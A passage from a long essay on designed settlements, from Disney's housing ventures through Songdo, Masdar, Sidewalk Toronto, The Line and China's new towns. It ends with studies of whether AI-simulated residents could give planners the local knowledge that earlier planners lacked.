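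Treating a home purchase as consent also leaves out the people who already live nearby. In Vineyard, Utah, developers are building a walkable downtown called Utah City around a commuter railway station, on 700 acres that were largely once a steelworks. The first two blocks of flats opened in 2026. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Can a walkable downtown thrive in the heart of suburban sprawl?* (2026) reports that a new mayor and new council members say voters elected them to undo policies that were too generous to developers. They object to the project's density and public funding, which came to $4.5 million in 2026 alone. "It's a gamble, but they shouldn't be gambling with city money," said Jacob Wood, one of the new council members.

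The complaint about money is fair, since Vineyard's taxpayers never chose to invest in the project. The complaint about density is harder to judge, because most of the people who would like to live in Utah City haven't moved there yet and so can't vote. If thousands move in, Vineyard's elections may go the other way. But David Lauret, another new member, says all the housing is for rent, so the people who move in will have less control over their homes than Celebration's owners had. In late November, *A walkable city of tomorrow is growing in suburban Utah* (Larsen, 2026) reported that there was still a backlash.

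By the time of Pollan's visit, Disney had decided not to build another Celebration. But in 2010 it began offering plots at Golden Oak, inside its Florida resort, and in 2022 it announced a housing business called Storyliving by Disney. Builders finished the first homes at Cotino, in Rancho Mirage, California, in 2025, and Disney expects to start selling homes at Asteria, in Pittsboro, North Carolina, by 2027.

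Celebration has no elected council, but Rancho Mirage and Pittsboro do, so residents of Disney's new projects there can vote for local officials who don't work for the company. But councils seldom regulate curtains and shrubs, and buyers will still need to check how long the developer can block changes to the rules they sign.

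## Whether data can replace local knowledge: Songdo, Masdar and Sidewalk Toronto

Disney wrote Celebration's rules before anyone moved in and then made them hard to change. Other builders have promised cities that keep adapting to their residents. Sensors would record how people used the streets, buildings and power supply, and software would adjust the settings in response. In its 2017 bid for a site in Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, said it expected the district to become "the most measurable community in the world".

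If this works, it answers Hayek, Jacobs and Scott, who all thought that planners couldn't know enough. The claim has roughly these steps:

1. Earlier planners lacked local knowledge, and their surveys soon went out of date.
2. Sensors record what people do all the time, including habits nobody would mention in a survey.
3. Software can change a traffic light or a heating system within minutes, so a mistake need not last for decades.
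4. An operator with enough sensors can therefore serve residents as well as someone who has lived among them for years.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth is much more doubtful.

### Songdo and Masdar against their targets

Songdo stands on land reclaimed from the sea near Seoul's main airport. The American developer Gale International began building Songdo's business district in 2005 with a South Korean partner, POSCO. Masdar City, in Abu Dhabi, is a state project that began in 2006 with a budget of $22 billion.

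| | Songdo: target | Songdo: latest | Masdar: target | Masdar: latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 250,000 or 500,000 by 2020 | Nearly 200,000 (2024) | 50,000 | 15,000 (2024) |
| Transport | Walking, cycling, public transport | Mostly cars, it seems | Driverless pods, no cars | Cars allowed, one short pod line |
| Energy | A quarter of a similar city's carbon | No sign that it met the goal | Zero carbon | Goal dropped |
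| Completion | About 2015 for the business district | Some zones unbuilt | 2016 | No firm date |

*Songdo City* (Jung, 2024) gives Songdo's population target as 500,000, while *Smart City Songdo?* (Peyrard and Gelézeau, 2020) gives it as 250,000. The larger figure may cover the whole free economic zone, which includes two other districts. Songdo missed both targets, but its population grew from about 70,000 in 2016 to 152,310 in 2019, so it isn't the ghost town that some newspapers described.

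This growth is weak evidence of the sensors' value. Flats in Songdo cost about half as much per square metre as those in central Seoul, and many residents commute to the capital. According to Jung, they moved for the lower prices or a quieter life.

### What works and what the builders dropped

Songdo's best-known system disposes of rubbish. A resident opens a chute with a smart card, and air pressure carries the bag through tubes to a central plant. Sensors in the chute reject badly sorted rubbish, and the operator can fine repeat offenders, but the sensors can't record a bag left outside. Jung calls the system efficient but reports that people still leave rubbish beside the bins, perhaps because there are too few of them or they are too much trouble to use.

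The developers also put a video screen in every home. Think:Act Magazine's *How smart can a city get?* describes a resident who could use hers to reach the caretaker or join an exercise class. People can now do most of this on a phone, and Peyrard and Gelézeau found Songdo "hardly smarter than any contemporary city", because people all over South Korea run their lives from smartphones. A block of flats may last 50 years but a screen may last only seven, so built-in technology is usually out of date for most of a building's life. John Habraken had proposed separating long-lived structures from short-lived fittings for much the same reason.

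Songdo's business district earned a green certificate that relies on predictions rather than metered use. Jung cites a 2015 thesis that found the average resident used more electricity and water than the average South Korean. Income may explain some of this gap, since better-off households tend to use more wherever they live.

Masdar's planners wanted to raise the whole city on a platform about seven metres high, with small driverless pods running underneath and only pedestrians above. The first ten passenger pods started running in 2010 and worked well enough. But that year, after the financial crisis, the developer gave up extending the platform because it cost too much and electric cars were improving. The pod network couldn't grow without the platform, so the developer never built the rest.

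Masdar also planned to generate all its power on site, but the 2010 review allowed it to buy renewable power from outside. In 2016 one of its managers, Chris Wan, told the Guardian that the city would get only about halfway to net zero, and that there was no point in squeezing solar panels inside the boundary just to meet a definition. His objection was reasonable, because a solar panel in the desert ten miles away cuts emissions just as well.

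One of Masdar's most successful features, its narrow, shaded streets, needs no data. The architects, Foster + Partners, studied old Arab towns and copied a street design that builders there had learned over centuries. The streets are noticeably cooler than the open ground nearby.

### How Songdo's residents live

In early 2013, Ilhan, Moehlmann and Stock surveyed Songdo residents about the city's digital services and found their information needs "more or less satisfied". A related paper, *Citizens’ acceptance of u-life services in the ubiquitous city Songdo*, argues that politicians and companies shaped the city without involving the people who live there, and that planners should survey residents to find out what they want. Planners would have much less need for such surveys if the city's sensors supplied local knowledge.

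Peyrard and Gelézeau did fieldwork in Songdo between 2014 and 2020. They found empty land next to new towers, and vegetable gardens in front of glamorous public buildings. Neither was on the master plan. They chose many interviewees for their expertise or because they had known them for a long time, so their account is better evidence of how some people live than of how many are content. Jung's review of other studies and news reports found that residents generally liked the amenities but often called the place artificial. Jung also counted 19 lanes of traffic at one junction.

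Songdo's residents are closely watched. Jung describes a surveillance network that picks out "abnormal actions and sounds" and alerts the police. Building managers watch the entrances, lifts and corridors of apartment blocks, according to the sociologist Martina Löw. Many residents may like this. *Fabrication Of Space* (Bartmanski, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes Songdo as an enclave that sells security to the rising middle class.

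Hambak Village, a poor neighbourhood on Songdo's edge, has Korean, Uzbek, Kazakh and Vietnamese residents. *How South Korea's Incheon Smart City Makes Forgotten Inequalities Visible* reports that the planners left it out of the new infrastructure. The village has serious waste problems, although nearby Songdo has one of the world's most elaborate rubbish systems.

Stanford University has run a smart-city research centre in Songdo with public money since 2021, but the centre is closing this year because of budgetary and operational problems, according to The Korea Times' *$12.3 million in Korean taxpayers' money wasted on Stanford Center Korea* (2026).

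### Sidewalk Toronto

In March 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public body created by the city, provincial and federal governments, invited bids to plan Quayside, 12 acres of old docklands. Sidewalk Labs won in October and promised US$50 million for the planning. It proposed timber towers, heated pavements, delivery robots in tunnels, and kerbside lanes that could switch from carrying traffic to holding market stalls during the day. Sensors would monitor much of this.

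The resignations began in July 2018, when Julie Di Lorenzo, a property developer, left Waterfront Toronto's board over the terms of its agreement with Sidewalk. In October Saadia Muzaffar, a technology entrepreneur, left its advisory panel, complaining that Waterfront Toronto was ignoring public distrust. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner whom Sidewalk had hired as an adviser, also resigned that month. She wanted every company in the district to remove identifying details from data as it was collected, and Sidewalk said it couldn't make other companies do so.

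In February 2019 the Toronto Star reported that Sidewalk hoped to develop a much larger area and take a share of its property taxes and rising land values. Ebenezer Howard had wanted rising land values to pay for a town's public services. Residents formed a campaign called Block Sidewalk, whose leaders included the open-government advocate Bianca Wylie. In April the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court to stop the project.

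Sidewalk published its plan in June 2019, after consulting more than 21,000 people. The plan ran to over 1,500 pages and proposed a 190-acre district, nearly 16 times the size of Quayside. It also proposed an independent "urban data trust" to control data from streets, parks, courtyards and other places where asking every passer-by for consent is impractical. Any organisation that wanted to install a sensor there, including Sidewalk, would have to tell the trust what it would collect and why. The trust could refuse permission, and the data would normally have to be anonymous.

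The trust was a serious attempt to limit the company's power, but it came late, and the company had designed the body that would police its own sensors. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, thought the province should update its privacy laws to deal with such projects. The trust would also have made decisions on everybody's behalf. Someone who disliked a camera on the way to the shops could have complained to the trust, but could have avoided the camera only by taking another street.

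In October 2019 Waterfront Toronto made Sidewalk agree to stay within the 12 acres, drop the data trust and follow existing privacy law. On 7 May 2020, weeks before Waterfront Toronto was due to make its final decision, Sidewalk cancelled the project. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" and said the company couldn't make the 12-acre project pay without giving up core parts of the plan.

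Wylie and other critics thought public opposition deserved much of the credit. The company's reason is believable, since the pandemic had just made it very hard to predict sale prices for flats and offices. Sidewalk had also accepted the October terms and carried on for six months. But the project covered only 12 acres because Waterfront Toronto, under public pressure, had refused the other 178. If the new technology cost $190 million to develop, for example, it would add $1 million an acre to a 190-acre district but nearly $16 million an acre to Quayside. The opposition probably left the project too small to survive a shock like the pandemic.

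The cancellation of Sidewalk's district shows that people can refuse measurement if they have elected governments to pressure before a company builds anything. Nobody lived in the district, so we can't tell whether sensor data would have helped planners understand its residents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, folded Sidewalk Labs into Google in 2021, and Waterfront Toronto has since planned a more ordinary mixed-use district at Quayside.

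### What a faster street can lose

Suppose 600 cars an hour drive along a shopping street and 200 people an hour cross it on foot. The operator sets its software to shorten car journeys, which gives cars longer green lights. Each car saves 30 seconds, or five hours of driving in total every hour. But pedestrians now wait a minute instead of 20 seconds, and 80 of the 200 stop crossing. They used to spend ten minutes each on the far side, looking in shops or chatting, so the street loses about 13 hours of this every hour, while the operator's screen shows only the five hours saved.

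At the next adjustment, the software gives cars still more time because fewer people are pressing the button at the crossing. A café loses its passing customers and closes, so fewer people have a reason to cross. The software then treats the drop in crossings, which resulted from its own earlier decision, as evidence that hardly anyone wants to cross.

More sensors would help with part of this, since cameras could count the missing pedestrians and a good operator would notice. But a camera can't easily distinguish a man enjoying a bench from one waiting for a late bus, or record why somebody no longer comes. The woman who runs the café could probably explain both. Someone also has to decide whether saving five hours of driving is worth losing 13 hours of street life, which measurement can't settle. In Scott's terms, sensors make a street more legible without supplying much of the local knowledge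 he had in mind.

Traffic engineers were ruining streets in this way long before smart sensors existed, so the fault lies mostly in the target. Sensors are very useful where people agree on the target. Everyone wants to find a leaking water main, and hardly anyone would object to a sensor that reports a broken lift. At Pruitt-Igoe even these sensors would have done little good, because the housing authority couldn't afford the repairs.

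The operator also learns less if residents can't refuse a service. Jung warns that if residents of a city like Songdo can't opt in or out, companies control residents' behavior by limiting what the technology allows. A resident who must use a smart card to throw away rubbish will appear in the data as a regular user even if she hates the system. If she could use an ordinary bin instead, the operator would find out that she disliked it. Ford's managers had the same problem when they made meals compulsory.

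### Woven City and The Line in late 2026

Toyota's Woven City, near Mount Fuji, handles consent better. The company announced it in 2020 as a town for about 2,000 people where firms could test products on residents in their daily lives. It opened in September 2025. Firms there have planned trials of pollen-free rooms, new kinds of vending machine, and a café for studying how coffee affects people's work. iMagazine's *Poligon Toyoty wychodzi poza mury* (2026) reports that the town had 30 test projects after its first year and that work has started on a second phase.

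About 100 people in 50 households lived there in August 2026, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Futuristic City Begins Recruiting Residents*. Toyota was then looking for about 25 more households from the surrounding prefecture to live there for two years from March 2027. These people will know that they are taking part in trials and when their stay ends. But most of the first residents were Toyota employees and their families, who may be reluctant to criticise an employer's project. Volunteers for a test town are also likely to be unusually fond of gadgets, so they may enjoy products that other people would find annoying.

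Saudi Arabia's plan for The Line was far larger. *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes the original design as two parallel mirrored walls of buildings, 170 kilometres long, 500 metres high and 200 metres wide overall, with room for nine million people and no cars. Residents would have everything they needed each day within a five-minute walk. An executive at NEOM, the state developer, said in 2022 that it would use 90 per cent of the data it could collect, compared with 1 per cent in existing smart cities.

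No amount of data could have made up for the city's long, narrow shape. Two residents picked at random would live about 57 kilometres apart on average, a third of the city's length, so anyone whose job, school or friends were more than a short walk away would depend on a very fast railway. If the same buildings were arranged in a circle with the same area, 34 square kilometres, the average distance would be about three kilometres.

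By 2024 NEOM had reportedly cut its goal for 2030 from 1.5 million residents to fewer than 300,000. According to Hochwarth, it now promises only "phased, demand-led" building. *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (Gulf Times, October 2026) reported that the government was also set to scrap a $2.5 billion stadium inside The Line. The government has not officially cancelled the city.

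Members of the Huwaitat tribe lived in villages on the site when planning began, and the government evicted many of them to make way for NEOM. One resident, Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, posted videos saying he would not leave, and in April 2020 Saudi security forces shot him dead.

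## How long to wait before judging a new city: China's new towns

Newspapers have called Songdo and Masdar ghost cities, but the phrase became popular through reports about China. In November 2009 an Al Jazeera reporter visited Kangbashi, a new district of the coal-mining city of Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The report's main point, according to *Fortune* (2021), was that a district meant for a million people had almost nobody in it. *Time* magazine published its own report in 2010. *Seeing ghosts* (Woodworth and Wallace, 2017) traces the label to these two reports and describes how journalists then began finding ghost cities all over the country.

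Wade Shepard, an American journalist who spent two and a half years visiting China's new towns, thought critics had judged them too early. In The Diplomat's *The Truth About China's Ghost Cities* (2015), he describes a new district of Xinyang that an American website had mocked in 2010 for being empty. When he went there in 2012, it was a building site. He pretended to be a buyer and learned that he couldn't move into a flat for another two or three years. According to Shepard (2015), China allows roughly 17 to 23 years to build a city, and hardly any of the new ones had reached their deadline by then.

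This is a good answer to critics who judge new towns by photographs of building sites. But asking people to wait 20 years protects bad projects from criticism as well as good ones, and some of the deadlines have now passed.

### Why China builds ahead of demand

China's local governments had to cover 80 per cent of their expenses while receiving 40 per cent of the country's tax revenue, according to World Bank figures that Shepard cites. They made up much of the difference by buying farmland cheaply, reclassifying it as urban and selling it to developers, which raised $438 billion in 2012. The law forbids developers to leave such land idle, so they build flats and shopping centres where few people live yet.

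Officials also have personal reasons to hurry. Woodworth and Wallace report that city leaders stay in a post for about three years on average, and their superiors judge them largely on economic growth. A mayor can build towers and a museum in that time but can't do much to fill them.

Buyers often do not plan to move in. For years banks paid almost no interest and owners paid no yearly tax on a home, while prices rose by about 10 per cent a year. A family that paid 500,000 yuan for a flat could expect to gain 50,000 yuan in the first year. If a tenant would have paid only 10,000 yuan in rent and worn out the new kitchen, it made sense to leave the flat empty. A developer can therefore sell every home in a district where few people live.

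Families who do want to live there wait for schools and shops to open, but these are slow to open where few people live. Local governments try to solve this problem by moving their own offices, schools and hospitals to the new district.

### Kangbashi

Ordos began building Kangbashi in about 2004, more than 20 kilometres from its old centre, Dongsheng, which was short of water. The original plan was for a million people. Shepard reports on Vagabond Journey that building slowed after the city had room for about 300,000. Ordos's chief publicity officer later said that the plan had been for 300,000 residents by the end of 2020, and that the media lacked patience. But the Deccan Herald had reported in 2010 that Kangbashi was supposed to have 300,000 residents by then.

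The last population figure below comes from the national census. The others come from Politis' *Kangbashi*, the property firm JLL, Otede in *Kangbashi*, and China Daily's *Ordos, the great metamorphosis of a ‘ghost town’* (2019).

| Date | Residents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | About 28,000 | Government figure |
| About 2014 | Nearly 50,000 | Official count |
| End of 2016 | 153,000 | District government report |
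| End of 2018 | 150,000 | Official account |
| 2020 | 118,796 | Census |

The figures up to 2018 seem to prove Shepard right. The drop in 2020 is harder to explain. The district had redrawn its boundary to leave out an area south of the river, but that area contained many of the empty blocks, so the change can't have removed many people. Some residents may have left, but it is more likely that the earlier figures were too high, since they came from a local government that badly wanted to lose its reputation for emptiness.

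The census figure is 12 per cent of the million people originally planned and 40 per cent of the 300,000 that Ordos later set as its goal for 2020. Kangbashi had sold nearly all its homes by the end of 2018, but many of them were probably empty. China Daily reported only 561 unsold homes, yet the district had 7.48 million square metres of housing, or about 63 for each person in the census. The national average in 2010 was about 30. People in Ordos are rich and may like big flats, which could explain part of the difference.

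The city government moved to Kangbashi in 2006, but many of its staff kept living in Dongsheng and drove to work, complaining that the new district had no supermarkets or clothes shops. Schools did more to attract residents. Otede describes how parents bought homes near the new district's best schools, while the government gave housing vouchers to people willing to move from the old city. Families who moved from Dongsheng added to Kangbashi's population but not to that of Ordos as a whole, so Kangbashi's growth overstates what Ordos gained.

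### Districts that filled

Zhengdong, a new district beside the city of Zhengzhou, was about nine years old when the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported miles of vacant housing there. The bank Standard Chartered estimated that occupancy rose from 30 per cent in 2012 to 60 per cent in 2014, and in 2015 *The Diplomat* reported 1.1 million residents. Zhengdong no longer looked like a ghost city, but it was still far short of the five million people its planners had hoped for within 20 years. Pudong, now Shanghai's financial district, was also mocked for years after it was built.

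Both districts adjoin big cities that were attracting migrants. Kangbashi is in the desert, some distance from a much smaller city whose income depended on the price of coal. Many small cities copied Pudong anyway. Dialogue Earth's *Time for a reality check on China’s ghost cities* reports that small cities gained 12 million people a year between 2000 and 2008 but 4 million a year from 2008 to 2012, while building faster.

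Pudong and Zhengdong are also the cases a defender of new towns would pick, much as critics pick Kangbashi. A government review that Woodworth and Wallace cite found plans for 3,500 new urban projects with room for 3.4 billion people, more than twice China's population. Developers will never build most of these projects, but even if they did, the projects couldn't all fill up, however long anyone waited.

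### Why the vacancy figures disagree

China had no official vacancy rate when Woodworth and Wallace wrote, and each way of estimating vacancy has its own errors. Estimates for major cities ranged from 7 to nearly 20 per cent, and Beijing's police had counted 29 per cent of the capital's homes as empty in 2012.

| Method | What it records | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Night lights | Brightness seen from space, or lit windows seen from the street | Street lamps light empty roads, and residents may be out |
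| Phone locations | Phones that are regularly in one place | It misses many children and old people |
| Electricity, water or gas | Homes that use more than a set minimum | A fridge left running can look like a resident |
| Census | People who usually live there | It comes once in ten years and counts people, not empty flats |

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. One Chinese ranking for 2014 used population density, with Erenhot, Qinzhou and Lhasa at the top. Another subtracted expected demand from the number of new homes expected in the next five years, then divided the result by the number of existing homes. Ordos, Yingkou and Ulanqab ranked worst. Spacious old towns do badly on the density measure, while the second measure identifies cities that are building too many homes, even if they are crowded.

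Chi, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *“Ghost Cities” Analysis Based on Positioning Data in China*, looked for empty housing estates rather than empty cities, using phone locations from 770 million users of the search engine Baidu between September 2014 and April 2015. They drew 25 squares around each estate, each 100 metres across, and added up the users in the six fullest. They estimated that a normal square would house 333 people, about 188 of them Baidu users. An estate at a quarter of that density would have 282 users in six squares, so they set the cutoff for a vacant estate at 300. They excluded estates with 60 users or fewer because these were probably too new.

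Most of the cities with large vacant areas were middle- or lower-ranked, and the empty estates were mainly on the outskirts or in new towns. Chi and colleagues named 20 of these cities, including Ordos, but withheld the ranking in case it affected property sales. They could also identify holiday resorts such as Rushan, on the coast, which filled up during the National Day holiday while Kangbashi's population fell.

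Only about 37 per cent of the people who worked in Kangbashi also lived there, according to the paper. This fits the stories of commuting officials, but the paper gives the same hours, 9 am to 6 pm, for locating both homes and workplaces. If that isn't a misprint, some of the people counted as residents were at work. The paper reports no growth in Kangbashi, but it covers less than eight months, which is too short to show much.

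Worldwide comparisons depend even more on definitions. *Inferring ghost cities on the globe in newly developed urban areas* (2024) scored 8,841 cities and classed the most ghostly 5 per cent, 442 of them, as ghost cities. Because this cut-off is relative, it would produce 442 ghost cities even if every city were nearly full. The United States, China and Italy had the most ghost cities by this measure.

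### Xiong'an and the housing slump

Xiong'an, about 100 kilometres from Beijing, is the largest current test. The government founded it in 2017 to move state firms, universities and hospitals out of the capital, and had spent about 610 billion yuan on it by January 2024, according to Bloomberg (2024). Ara's *The "modern socialist city" that Xi Jinping dreams of* (2026) gives its planned population as five million.

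China Daily reports that Xiong'an's population has grown from about 1.05 million in 2017 to 1.41 million. The earlier figure is the population of the towns and villages that were already there, so the new city has added at most about 360,000 people. Reuters' *China's Xi urges progress in his 'city of the future' project* (2026) still described the centre as sparsely populated in March. Basic completion is not due until 2035, so it is too early to say that Xiong'an has failed to fill.

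The government is already filling Xiong'an. State firms have moved their headquarters there because the leadership told them to. The first four university campuses will open in autumn 2027, according to 新华每日电讯's *“未来之城”风采初显* (2026). One newcomer in China Daily's *Work-life balance tips scales in Xiong'an's favor* pays 10,000 yuan a year for a two-bedroom flat, and the local government gives her a living subsidy of 1,000 yuan a month, which more than covers her rent.

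By the end of 2025, 169,000 people displaced by construction had moved into new flats. Global Times' *Five years after relocation, former villagers thrive in the smart communities* (2026) reports that a lottery gave each household two or three flats in different compounds. Community staff did not know who lived where, so they counted lit windows at night and knocked on those doors the next day. They now watch the water and gas meters and visit when one starts running. Satellite and phone data give different answers about occupancy, which is unsurprising given the trouble staff had on site.

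Falling house prices have changed the prospects of half-empty districts by giving owners of empty flats a good reason to sell or find tenants. In November 2026 resale prices across 100 Chinese cities were 6.39 per cent lower than a year earlier, and only Shanghai's rose over the month, according to 愛傳媒's *大陸房市冷熱兩樣情！百城二手房價99城下跌 僅上海逆勢漲 房貸貼息難止跌* (2026). At that rate, the owner of an empty flat worth 500,000 yuan loses about 32,000 yuan a year.

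This could help new towns by making flats affordable for people who want to live in them. Yicai Global's *China's Pre-Owned Home Sales by Area Rise 11.4% in First 10 Months* (2026) shows that sales of existing homes are rising, though many buyers will prefer established cities. But developers are also buying less land, which leaves local governments with less money for schools and buses. The slump will probably do the least harm to districts that already have these services. Official figures in Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026) show that the stock of unsold new homes has fallen for eight months in a row. As Kangbashi's 561 unsold homes suggest, however, that figure is little guide to how many homes are empty.

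### Egypt's new capital

Egypt's government announced a new capital in the desert east of Cairo in 2015 and finished moving its ministries there in 2023. According to CairoScene's *New Capital Targets 250,000 Residents Within Three Years*, the city had about 30,000 residents in October 2026. That is about as many as Kangbashi had in 2010 and less than half a per cent of the 6.5 million planned. Many ministry workers presumably commute, as officials in Ordos did.

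The head of the company developing the city expects 60,000 residents by the end of 2026 and 250,000 within three years. Meeting the 2026 target would take about 10,000 arrivals a month. The central bank and 18 other banks are due to move to the city. The company says residential land now sells for nearly five times its first price, but much of that increase is inflation, since the Egyptian pound has lost most of its value since 2016. The government also pays the company about 7 billion pounds a year in rent, so the company can do well for a long time without many residents.

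### What a full city proves

A city fills up either because people want to live there or because someone moves them. Banks that follow a ministry and parents who follow a school may not care about the street plan. A full city doesn't show that its plan attracted people, that residents live as the planners intended, or that they are better off than they would have been elsewhere.

Xiong'an's planners want people to have everyday services within a 15-minute walk. Liu Binghui, a former villager in his early sixties, told Global Times that he can now walk to his granddaughter's school, his wife's doctor and the park, and that he likes this. But the newspaper is state-owned and set out to rebut claims that villagers had suffered, so it was unlikely to quote anyone who regretted leaving their village.

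Different questions become answerable at different ages.

| Age of the city | What to measure | Why at that age |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | How many finished homes have people in them; which schools, clinics and shops are open; how the people who lost land or houses are doing | Population targets are still far off, but displaced people have already paid the cost |
| 20 years | Population against the first published target, within the first boundary; how many residents came without an order or a subsidy; their incomes and health compared with similar families who stayed away | The planners' own deadline has usually arrived |
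| 50 years | The cost of repairs and who pays; whether grown-up children stay; what replaced the first employers | Buildings and pipes are wearing out, and the original industries may have gone |

Someone independent of the developer needs to record the city's target and boundary before building starts. Otherwise a city can meet its target by lowering it, or raise its occupancy by redrawing the boundary, as Kangbashi could.

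Xiong'an's lottery could provide unusually good evidence about design. If it was fair, chance alone decided which families got flats close to a school, a clinic or a park. Researchers could compare these families after five and 20 years with families whose flats were further away. They would need to group each family by the flats it drew rather than by where it lived, because families that drew several flats could choose between them. The comparison would show whether a short walk to services changes people's habits or health. To find out whether the villagers gained by moving at all, researchers would also need to follow people in similar villages that the government left alone.

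## Whether these failures warn against AI systems designing ways of life

Community staff in Xiong'an counted lit windows to find out which flats had people in them. An AI system could talk to every household each week, keep a record of what people said, and adjust the buses, clinics and rents to suit. Some writers conclude that AI could succeed where earlier planners failed. Others expect it to repeat their failures with more power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

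1. Designers of settlements failed for reasons we can identify. They knew too little about the residents, made them dependent, and could not or would not correct their mistakes.
2. AI systems that plan or steer how people live would have the same weaknesses.
3. We should therefore expect these systems to fail in similar ways.

None of the best-known designed settlements had an AI system as its planner, so the evidence on both sides is indirect. The argument that these failures warn against AI planners also leaves out some causes of the failures. Leaf blight ruined Ford's plantation, and St. Louis was losing people whatever its housing authority did. An AI system might have saved Ford money by finding records of earlier attempts to plant rubber in Brazil, but it could not have filled the vacant apartments at Pruitt-Igoe.

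### The case that AI can learn enough

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a careful case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's objection to central planning. They think AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a head office can copy. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but with Walmart's sales data, the executive can now know better than the shopkeeper.

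Their model compares a head office with local managers, for example in a chain of cafés. It uses two numbers. Lambda (λ) is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés. Alpha (α) is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without head office. If there are N similar cafés and head office can keep track of K of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

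λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can follow only 50 of them, coordination has to make a manager's effort at least 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets it follow all 100, then 1.2 times is enough. Something similar happened before modern AI, in the 1980s, when a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

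Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines handle rare situations and unusual tastes less well, though they expect these exceptions to shrink. Their model also measures only what the cafés produce, but residents of a town may care about making their own decisions even when a head office would make slightly better ones.

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, use Scott's idea of legibility in AI's favour. They argue that states reduced people to numbers because no office could read a million life stories, but language models can. A housing register might record four people in two rooms. A paragraph from the family could add that the grandmother works nights, so a flat beside a playground would keep her awake during the day.

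Planners could also test their ideas on simulated residents, which are language models that answer as a particular person or type of person might. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a system in which simulated residents judged a plan and a planning program kept revising it in response. The paper argues that such methods bring more varied points of view into planning.

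### How closely simulated residents match real ones

Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered other questions as each person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by how consistently each person repeated their answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports scores of 0.83 on a general social survey and 0.66 on economic games. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey.

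Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", simulations of real people based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce the differences between people.

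| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' answers were 75 per cent accurate, but random answers get 63 per cent. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that a planner would learn about as much about the average by asking ten people.

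Kinzinger and Hartmann did better with 500 members of a long-running German survey, reaching 78.8 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 in their best versions. Squaring the correlations suggests that their twins captured about 35 per cent of the differences between people, against 4 per cent for Peng and colleagues' twins. But they tested the twins on questions from the same survey that supplied the model with people's earlier answers, which probably made the test answers easier to predict.

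The test closest to town planning concerns affordable housing. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which 843 Americans rated a proposed development two miles from their home and the same development an eighth of a mile away. On a four-point scale, homeowners' support fell by 0.285 points more than renters' when the project was closer. The best of eight models produced a difference of 0.242 points, which is close. However, its answers within each group of residents typically had only about a tenth of the variance of real people's, and changing the order of the questions moved its result by 0.367 points, more than the difference between owners and renters in the survey.

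The studies used small, older models rather than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the figures will probably improve. How planners use the models matters more. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that a simulation can match an average without predicting which individuals produce it. An average may be enough to decide how many buses to run, but it won't identify the grandmother who sleeps during the day. *CityReal* (2026), which simulates the behaviour of a whole city, advises planners to use simulated people for early exploration, not as a substitute for residents.

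### What people learn only by living there

Some critics think even a perfect survey would miss part of what a planner needs. *AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay, gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's market research in the 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company's co-founder launched it anyway. People wanted one partly because it now existed. Similarly, a family that has always had its own kitchen can't say much about how it would feel after five years of communal meals.

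This objection is stronger the more a plan departs from what people already do. A model trained on how people live in ordinary flats has plenty of evidence about a slightly larger flat but very little about a new kind of household. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which compares centralized and dispersed computer planning, states that its experiment leaves out this kind of discovery. A defender of AI can reply that human founders couldn't predict the future any better, and that an AI system could learn from small trials, though the knowledge would then come from the people in those trials.

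*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies Scott's account of practical knowledge, or mētis, to computer work. Li thinks AI can gradually absorb familiarity with a particular system, such as how a database behaves under load, but argues that other knowledge is destroyed by writing it down. For example, a doctor and a dying patient may work out what "quality of life" means to the patient only by talking about it. This is a good argument against planning from records, but it is less convincing against AI in general, because a language model can also hold a conversation in which the patient may work something out.

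Even the AI company Thinking Machines appeals to Hayek, saying that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because useful knowledge is local and fleeting (quoted by the economics blogger DBx, 2026). The economist Acemoglu (2023) also reads Hayek as making a general case for decentralisation.

A planner who collects good information can still misuse it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a town's AI system is meant to reduce loneliness, which it measures with a weekly question. Anyone who reports feeling lonely gets three invitations and a visit. Some residents enjoy this, but others start answering "fine" to be left alone. Reported loneliness falls, and the system sends more invitations because they seem to work.

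### Consulting everyone

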